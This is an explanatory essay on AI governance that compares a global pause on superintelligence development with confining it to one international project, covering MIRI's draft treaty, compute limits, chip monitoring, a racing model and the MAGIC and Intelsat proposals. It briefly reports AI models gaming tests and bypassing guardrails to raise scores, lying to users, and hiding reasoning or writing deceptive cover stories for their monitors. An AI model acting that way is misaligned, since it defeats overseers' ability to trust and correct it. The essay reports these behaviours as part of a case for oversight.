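# Pausing superintelligence development or confining it to one international project: which could last, and which could be achieved

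## What a pause and a restriction would each stop

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence substantially better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and some researchers expect one of them to succeed before anyone knows how to control the result. Two strategies aim to prevent this through international agreement. A *pause* stops work on more capable AI systems everywhere. A *restriction* bans that work for everyone except a single international project, which would build superintelligence first and, its supporters hope, carefully.

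Both proposals are meant to prevent loss of control. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe this danger as AI disempowering humanity while pursuing goals that do not match humanity's interests. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and think this will happen by default if superintelligence arrives soon, probably causing human extinction. Others put the odds much lower, but the argument for delay does not depend on MIRI's estimate. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, argues that safety research takes time, and that at each stage developers need enough of it to be sure the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. This remains true even if AI systems do most of the research.

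### Superintelligence and alignment

Because the definition says "all", a system that surpasses people in only one field is not a superintelligence. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. That is superhuman mathematics, but a superintelligence would also have to negotiate better than the best diplomats and plan better than the best generals. Mills (2026) reports for the news site Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the two companies' internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Barnett and Scher use a slightly looser test, that the system substantially surpasses humanity in all *strategically relevant* activities, so a system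 that wrote bad poetry could still pass.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A company that wants a model to write working software might reward it in training whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, which earns the same reward. Mills reports that more capable systems get better at this sort of gaming and will bypass safety guardrails if cheating raises their score. This failure is a nuisance in a coding assistant, but it becomes loss of control when people can no longer correct the system.

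### Capability comes from compute and algorithms together

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit for counting computing power, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 of these chips almost four months at full speed, and longer in practice. People who want to limit AI development look first at compute, because chips are physical objects from what Carlsmith calls a very specific supply chain.

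Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. If researchers find a way of training that gets the same model from a quarter of the operations, every chip they own now goes four times as far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses Anthropic's name for such discoveries, "compute multipliers", and treats overall capability as a product:

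effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A run of 10²⁶ operations with methods ten times better thus matches a run of 10²⁷ with the old methods. A treaty that froze every training run at its present size would still let capability rise as fast as researchers found better methods, and one that banned only research into methods would still let anyone with money buy more chips. *Frontier development*, which a pause or a restriction forbids, therefore has to mean both designing and training AI systems more capable than any that exist.

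The two factors are not fully independent, though, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a very simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. On that model, a treaty that cut experimental compute a hundredfold but left research labour unchanged would slow algorithmic progress tenfold, not stop it. The model is crude, but it seems right that controlling chips gives some control over algorithmic progress.

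An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that happens because AI systems do the AI research. A model discovers a better training method, the method makes the next model a better researcher, and that model finds the next improvement sooner. Whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down depends on whether the AI researchers improve faster than new discoveries become harder to find.

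Cotra estimates how much help AI has to provide before overall progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of chips and algorithms add up. Suppose each has been adding one unit a year, for a total of two. To reach four while chips still add one, algorithms have to add three, so algorithmic progress must triple. If chips had been adding only half as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress would have to be two and a half times as fast. Cotra's estimate covers both cases, with a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Because labour is only one of two inputs to discovery, the boost to labour has to be the square of that, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the boost needed to keep up the new pace keeps growing. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold and calls the figure very uncertain. Staff at Anthropic informally put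 their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

A ban therefore has to cover more than human researchers and new training runs. A laboratory with a good enough existing model and the chips to run it can use that model as a research workforce.

### The same ban, with and without an exception

A pause is an agreed worldwide stop to frontier development, either for a set term or until stated conditions are met. Barnett and Scher want a conditional pause. Their "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems that lasts until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", which they think could take decades. Before the Halt they would build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping on demand, and they argue that even people who see no need to stop yet should want it. MIRI has since drafted an agreement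 for this kind of pause.

A restriction bans frontier development for everyone except one authorised international project. A company in California or a state laboratory in Beijing that is not part of the project may not design or train a more capable system, just as under a pause. The enforcement needed is also much the same. Under either policy, inspectors have to know where the large stocks of chips are and what is running on them, somebody has to search for hidden data centres, and governments have to punish whoever runs them. Anyone who thinks that no government could verify a pause should therefore have the same doubt about a restriction.

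A pause stops everyone from advancing the frontier, so any training run above the line is a violation, whoever carries it out. A restriction lets one institution continue, so governments have to agree on who funds it, who staffs it and who commands the finished system. They also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them gets the forbidden capability without doing any forbidden development. A pause avoids these problems while it lasts, but it doesn't settle who builds superintelligence afterwards, if anyone does.

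In practice, the distinction between a pause and a restriction can blur. Carlsmith points out that the most extreme shutdowns concentrate on prohibition and can neglect the alignment research that the delay is supposed to allow. Some of that research requires experiments on capable models. If a pause licenses a few laboratories to run these experiments, it has an exception, as a restriction does, but it is still a pause because those laboratories may not go beyond the existing frontier.

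Terms in this debate are used inconsistently. "Halt", "moratorium" and "shutdown" usually mean a pause, often a long one. An "international AGI project" is the body that a restriction exempts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. One proposal models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. "Controlled takeoff" has a looser meaning. Its advocates, like many advocates of a shutdown, want governments to gather AI chips where inspectors can monitor them, but they want frontier research to continue slowly, with AI systems doing much of the alignment work. One project or several could do this. If many developers work under a shared, slowly rising limit on capability, it becomes a *supervised slowdown*, the main compromise between the two strategies.

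Two related ideas differ from both a pause and a restriction. Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project", in which the American government races ahead and then imposes its control on everyone else. That also ends with one developer, but through an American victory rather than an agreement. Carlsmith describes "burning a lead", in which a front-runner slows down alone and uses the time to work on safety. This doesn't require anyone else's consent, but the front-runner has only as much time as its lead gives it.

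### Starting an agreement and keeping it

Whether either strategy is worth pursuing depends on its feasibility (whether governments could start it) and its durability (whether it would then last long enough to matter). A strategy can have one without the other. A six-month pause among a handful of companies might be fairly easy to start, but it would expire before researchers had solved anything. Governments might never sign a treaty that put resident inspectors in every large data centre, even though it might last for decades once in force.

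"Long enough" also means different things for the two strategies. A pause has to last until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and the research has to be done without the help of more capable models. A restriction has to last until the project finishes, which could well be sooner, because the project may study and use the systems it builds. Until then, though, the project's rivals know that it is building what they have given up.

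Agreements can lapse for ordinary political reasons, such as when an election replaces a leader who believed in the treaty, or a rising power no longer sees why it should keep to terms it accepted when it was weaker. They can also become harder to enforce. As hidden data centres become easier to build and better algorithms allow smaller ones to train frontier models, inspectors may lose the ability to enforce an agreement within ten years.

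### Why the choice is pressing in late 2026

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the nonprofit where Cotra works, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its researchers had access to internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4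 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If progress really is twice as fast, AI systems will advance as much during two years of treaty negotiations as they would have in four years at the old pace.

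Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this situation. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Early in November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November it said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already met it on observed progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It concludes that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic was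 preparing to sell stock at the time. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or around $60 billion, which gives some idea of the commercial pressure against stopping.

Control has not kept pace. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These sources are anonymous, but what the companies have done since fits their account. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports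 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on 30 November. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that building smarter AI remains imperative. These measures fall far short of a pause. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei does support a pause if it is global and includes China. He rates the chance of China joining as "very low", "but we should try".

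## The case for a long worldwide pause

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. Four of their colleagues then drafted a treaty that governments should sign if they believe this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the full text, with a commentary on each article.

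### Why nobody should build it yet

Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions, until the system's outputs score well. Nobody can read those weights well enough to tell what the system is aiming at, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Models still lie to users and game tests, although companies have tried hard to stop them. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on course to solve the much harder problem of aligning a system smarter than they are.

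Every builder faces this problem, because a cautious company trains its models in the same way as a reckless one, and so would a government laboratory or an international agency. Supporters of a pause and supporters of a restriction disagree about whether the main danger is haste or ignorance. A single project without competitors can remove the danger of haste by slowing down, but if the main danger is ignorance, it would still make the same fatal mistake later.

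A country also cannot protect itself by staying out of the race, because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten people everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The ban therefore has to cover countries that refuse to sign it. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold back other countries without every government's consent.

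The authors say that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a long worldwide pause. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Nuclear regulators require precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

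That comparison is a strong argument against racing, but a much weaker one for preferring a pause to a single international project. That choice depends on how much of the 10% risk a careful project could remove and how likely a decades-long treaty is to fail. Someone who thinks care would reduce the risk to 1% could reasonably prefer the project. Yudkowsky and Soares think care would hardly help, given present knowledge.

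### What the draft agreement forbids

Scher and colleagues would prefer to ban models based on what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training compute instead.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected compute beforehand, and uses only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree. |
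| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Companies could keep running those models but could not train them much further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed the same ceiling. But training methods were becoming roughly three times more efficient each year, so 10²⁴ operations produced a considerably better model in 2025 than in 2023. The newer draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

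To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in 2026, compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The number follows from the training limits. At the low numerical precision that developers can use for training, and at half of its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. To reach the prohibited level, sixteen of them would need

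10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. A hundred chips would need about four months, and 100,000 would need less than three hours.

Under the plan, governments would therefore find the biggest clusters first. They would register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by the tenth day and those of 100 by the hundredth. Except at the very largest sites, these deadlines fall slightly before an owner could complete a forbidden run. Registering clusters close to the 16-chip limit might take until the second year, although the treaty text gives governments only 120 days.

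Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment on site. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Officials would track every new AI chip from the factory onwards, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none.

The research ban covers work on better training methods for general-purpose systems, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across small sites that inspectors would miss. Nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Researchers could still build systems for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, and officials could exempt safety evaluations even from the training ceiling. A new international office would decide which projects fall under the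 ban. To catch violations, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

### Who would run and enforce it

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement, and both would have to consent to every decision. They lead the world in AI, and a small council can change the rules quickly. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave the job to fifteen countries that would decide by majority vote.

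The smaller council probably makes the treaty easier for the United States and China to sign. But short-notice inspections of suspicious sites need the Council's consent, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory, which it couldn't do alone under majority voting. Each would therefore have to rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

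A member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed or time was short, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would not need the Council's permission, though the Council would review the attack afterwards. Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured strike. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory, so the clause is more likely to restrain smaller countries than the two that matter most.

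A country may leave the agreement with twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The remaining members may still act against any attempt it makes to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to accept all this only gradually. In the path they sketch, the United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals. They then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. Next they negotiate limits and test inspection methods together before the full agreement comes into force. In a footnote to their version, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against small first steps that leave research running, because they think the situation is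 already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

### Why decades, and why not wait

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially. But nobody knows how hard alignment is, and five years might not be enough. Their agreement therefore has no expiry date, and the Council can loosen it only if both members agree. A five-year treaty would require both governments to sign again in year five, when one of them might prefer to race. Leaders could still end an open-ended pause early if researchers solved alignment. But the consent rule also lets either country block the end of the pause, which adds to the fear that it would become permanent.

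Governments would also need time to address problems that alignment does not solve, such as mass unemployment and the power superintelligence would give whoever controls it. AI systems might shorten the wait by doing alignment research themselves, but the authors doubt that early ones would be both capable and trustworthy enough.

Before lifting the ban, governments might ask for several years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might also set up a cautious, globally monitored development project. If that project were the only one allowed, the pause would be followed by a restriction of development to one project. Miotti's treaty comes even closer to this, because its international agency would study powerful systems itself, and the ban could end once the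 agency had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. A supporter of a pause can therefore accept a single international project, provided that people know enough about safety before it starts.

However, the conditions for lifting the ban are vague on the crucial question of how much evidence would be enough. While the ban lasts, researchers would mostly have existing models to work on, and methods that succeed with those may fail with a superintelligence. Somebody would eventually have to decide that the evidence was good enough without having tested the methods on one.

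The ban is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. The draft limits what people may train but leaves them largely free to run the models they already have, which is safe only while those models are harmless. Once a model can do AI research, inspectors would have to find out what people are using each large cluster for, which is much harder than telling whether the cluster is training or running a model.

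In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously have this ability. METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that the best models now have it. Governments that adopted the draft today would have to either police the use of existing models as well or rely heavily on a clause that makes owners switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Either option would make the agreement more intrusive or more expensive than Scher and colleagues intended.

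### Whether a shutdown is simpler than a slowdown

Many people who share MIRI's worries still prefer a controlled takeoff because they think governments would never agree to a shutdown. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the internet forum LessWrong, supports a shutdown and doubts it would be much harder to achieve than a controlled takeoff, because both plans begin with gathering the world's AI chips for inspection. That is already an enormous political step, and leaders who had taken it would have to see the danger as serious enough to consider other measures that require sacrifice.

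From there, Arnold argues, a shutdown is the simpler plan. Inspectors have to check that nobody is doing a large training run, whereas in a controlled takeoff officials have to keep judging which large runs are safe enough as the models improve and companies lobby for favourable treatment. Rivals can also agree more easily that everyone will stop than that everyone will go slowly and take the right precautions. And a shutdown removes the commercial pressure that tempts a company to decide its next model is safe. Arnold admits that banning research brings back some of the difficult judgements, such as whether the ban covers work on understanding a model's internals.

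Under MIRI's draft, an inspector can count operations to check whether a training run exceeds the 10²⁴ ceiling. But it takes expert judgement to decide whether a research project would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or which medical or safety projects deserve an exemption. A shutdown is therefore simpler to police while AI progress depends mainly on compute, and it loses some of that advantage as algorithms become more important.

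One critic who replied to Arnold agreed that a shutdown is simpler but thought a controlled takeoff much more viable. Political leaders tend to be old, and some might privately accept a 20% risk of extinction for a chance that superintelligence would keep them from dying of natural causes. The critic expected such leaders to continue development in secret, whatever agreement they had signed. Arnold asked why they would cheat on a shutdown but not on a controlled takeoff, since both begin with the same control over chips. The question is fair, but leaders would be more tempted to cheat on a shutdown, because a controlled takeoff might delay life-extending medicine by only a few years, while a pause of several decades would keep an ageing leader from ever receiving it.

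Another reply was that a shutdown might stop safety research that needs better models, last for some years and then collapse, after which developers would rush through the remaining stages at much the same risk as before. The person who raised this thought a successful controlled takeoff was more likely than a shutdown long enough to solve alignment without very capable models, though a short shutdown to prepare for a controlled takeoff seemed reasonable. Arnold's point about simplicity does not answer this objection, because governments could enforce a simple ban perfectly and researchers could still be unable to use the years gained.

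### Dismantling the chip supply chain

A stricter kind of pause would get rid of the chips altogether. David Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes that governments close the factories that make advanced AI chips, compensate the companies, and buy back chips that are still unaccounted for, perhaps at well above market price. Governments might have to monitor former industry workers, but Krueger thinks they could avoid mass surveillance.

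The plan is conceivable because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, using lenses from the German company Zeiss. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, likewise describes stopping production as simple, with only a few key suppliers to monitor. China's chip industry lags behind but already makes some notable AI chips, so China would have to close factories too. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI itself, since phones and laptops have not improved much lately.

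The main benefit of eliminating the chips and factories is that other countries would have more time to intervene if one country broke MIRI's agreement. A country that still had large data centres might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If the chips and factories were gone, Scher and colleagues estimate, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips anyway, because existing models are useful and they think monitoring can work.

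Destroying most of the chips would also make any hidden ones more valuable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. A secret project with 100,000 of them would be one of many large AI projects today, but it might be the largest if the rest of the world's chips were destroyed. Krueger accepts that the plan gets less effective every year, as more chips spread and hidden stocks become harder to rule out.

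### Research bans and surveillance

Scher and colleagues agree with their critics that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They consider it unavoidable here, because better methods could eventually let people build superintelligence on hardware that the agreement permits. They also cite precedents. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produces it. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 voluntarily gave up certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

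These precedents give only partial support. American courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The Asilomar biologists chose their own limits, whereas MIRI's draft would impose limits on people who disagree with them. The draft also suggests in a footnote that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

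The ban looks more workable than it sounds, because few people do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of most of them. Most researchers also want legal jobs, and no company could openly spend billions on illegal research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might still develop an entirely new approach unnoticed. AI systems also now do a growing share of the research, and inspectors cannot monitor them by interviewing staff or checking where people work.

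Critics of chip monitoring worry that a government able to inspect every large computer would abuse the power. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They propose to limit abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly and sharing control among several countries. They also point out that American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

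*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A, a proposal for a supervised slowdown that would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and admit inspectors. American makers and sellers of controlled medicines such as Xanax already follow similar rules, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Plan A's rules would cover AI chips such as the H100, which costs around $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. In January 2026 the Trump administration imposed several similar duties on chip makers, including identity checks on their customers, as part of a policy on sales to China, and hardly anyone complained. The post acknowledges that Plan A has drawbacks. It would ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and might eventually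 require a tax on consumer hardware.

This is a good defence of monitoring chips, but MIRI's draft would also monitor people. Unlike the rules on Xanax, the draft would make companies stop much of the research that Plan A would have them publish, and would have governments follow the careers of the people who used to do it.

However, dropping the research ban would not necessarily leave people freer. If methods keep improving, smaller and smaller clusters become dangerous, until governments have to choose between monitoring home computers and giving up on the pause. Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

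## The case for a single international project

Supporters of a single international project want a shorter wait for superintelligence than a long pause would require, so they would let one developer continue, with no competitor close enough to make it rush.

### How competition makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how haste could lead to disaster. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so taking fewer precautions is a good way to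 win.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

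ε × *se*/µ = ε/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, everyone takes full precautions. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks, while the gain from getting ahead stays the same. A lone team has no rivals, so it takes every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. But in the high-enmity column, merging five teams into two removes only 30 of the 80 percentage points. The other 50 remain until there is only one team, so a "single" project that leaves out one hostile competitor gets less than half the benefit.

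A clear lead can also make a project safer. If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With a large enough lead, it can choose total safety even though rivals remain. On average, though, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because the leader often learns that a rival is close behind. At µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67%.

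Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. But at enmity 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when µ exceeds about 3.8, and at that point the risk is about 5% with either number of teams.

The model assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another and that each makes a single choice instead of adjusting over a long race. Most importantly, it assumes that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by giving up enough speed, which MIRI denies. It also cannot represent an AI that works as intended for an owner who then abuses it. The model gives a good reason to expect less haste from a monopoly, but little reassurance to someone who worries more about tyranny or about developers not knowing how to make AI safe.

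### MAGIC: a monopoly that starts with a ban

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a treaty organisation that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ operations outside the organisation, the same ceiling as in MIRI's later draft. The governments would also track AI chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The ceiling would come down as methods improved.

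MAGIC's researchers would start with systems at about the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that were equally capable but provably safe, rather than simply training bigger models. If they succeeded, they would move on slowly to more capable systems. If they couldn't prove that a design was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. This partly answers the objection that a careful agency would train models in the same way as a reckless company. It also means that MAGIC might go for years at a time without making more progress than a pause would allow.

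Safer designs would probably be weaker than ordinary models that use the same compute, so a company that adopted them would lose customers to one that didn't. This is partly why Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same argument and pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute, so that MAGIC's researchers need not race anyone. However, Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safer architectures are only a theoretical possibility, with little empirical evidence to support them.

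One proposal for a single international project would isolate the facility from the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups, and threaten leakers with prison. It cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. That project employed about 130,000 people and was kept secret from the public from 1942 to 1946, but Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the plutonium bomb.

To give every country a reason to obey the ban, the proposal would let all of them join and share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. For security, however, only a small, vetted group could do the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that a single centre might produce less varied safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a possible remedy. They do not discuss whether governments would accept any of this. Miotti, one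 of Hausenloy's co-authors, has since put more weight on the ban, urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to act without waiting for another warning.

### CERN for AI: a coalition that grows

CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where many countries share particle accelerators that few could afford alone. People use "CERN for AI" to mean several different things. For example, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) applies the label to a scientific community's response to AI, which is unrelated to a monopoly on superintelligence.

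In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes that companies and countries work together on a civilian project. They would first design chips and data centres secure enough to keep the most capable thieves from stealing a model. Next they would test one another's models, pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. Only then would they combine their computing power and discoveries to build AI far beyond human level. Finally, they would spread the benefits, often through weaker versions of the system.

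The order of the stages matters because the capability-building stage would probably speed up AI development. Companies that had each made different discoveries would share them, and chips used for safety research would switch to training. If the project did this before it had good security, others could steal a more capable model.

MAGIC needs a worldwide ban at the start, whereas Brundage's coalition could begin with two companies. One might commit 1% of its compute, the other might match it, and the first might then offer 3%. Companies and governments could also make promises that bind them only once enough others have signed. The coalition is therefore easier to start, but it is slower to produce the safety that the racing model attributes to a monopoly, because it remains one of several competing teams until it is far ahead or governments outlaw the others.

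### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a more detailed constitution in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He takes AGI to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and expects the project to go on to superintelligence. The plan is named after Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

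MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founders. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries, including China, could buy shares, as could large companies, but the companies would not get a vote. The United States would own 52% of the project, the other eight founders 15% between them, and later investors up to 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing.

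A country would be in good standing if it didn't train models above 10²⁷ operations without permission and didn't attack members. It would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of 10% of the profits. Half of that 10% would be split equally among countries and half by population. If the project made $1 trillion a year and every country qualified, each would receive about $260 million plus roughly $6 per inhabitant. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The ban would therefore rely on money and market access, whereas MIRI's draft would ultimately rely on force. The training limit is also a thousand times higher than MIRI's, although members would have to admit inspectors to check that their larger models could not automate AI research.

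The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the system, and would pay for training runs 3 to 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead of competitors that it can slow down or stop at dangerous moments. Governments could help by ordering chips years in advance and making it easier to build new power stations.

#### What the United States could decide alone

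| Decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | A simple majority of votes, which the United States has |
| Choosing the developer, constraining the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing its weights, transferring commercial rights, excluding a member, judging good standing, enforcing or amending the treaty | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of the founders |
| Unlocking the encrypted weights | Two thirds of the founders |

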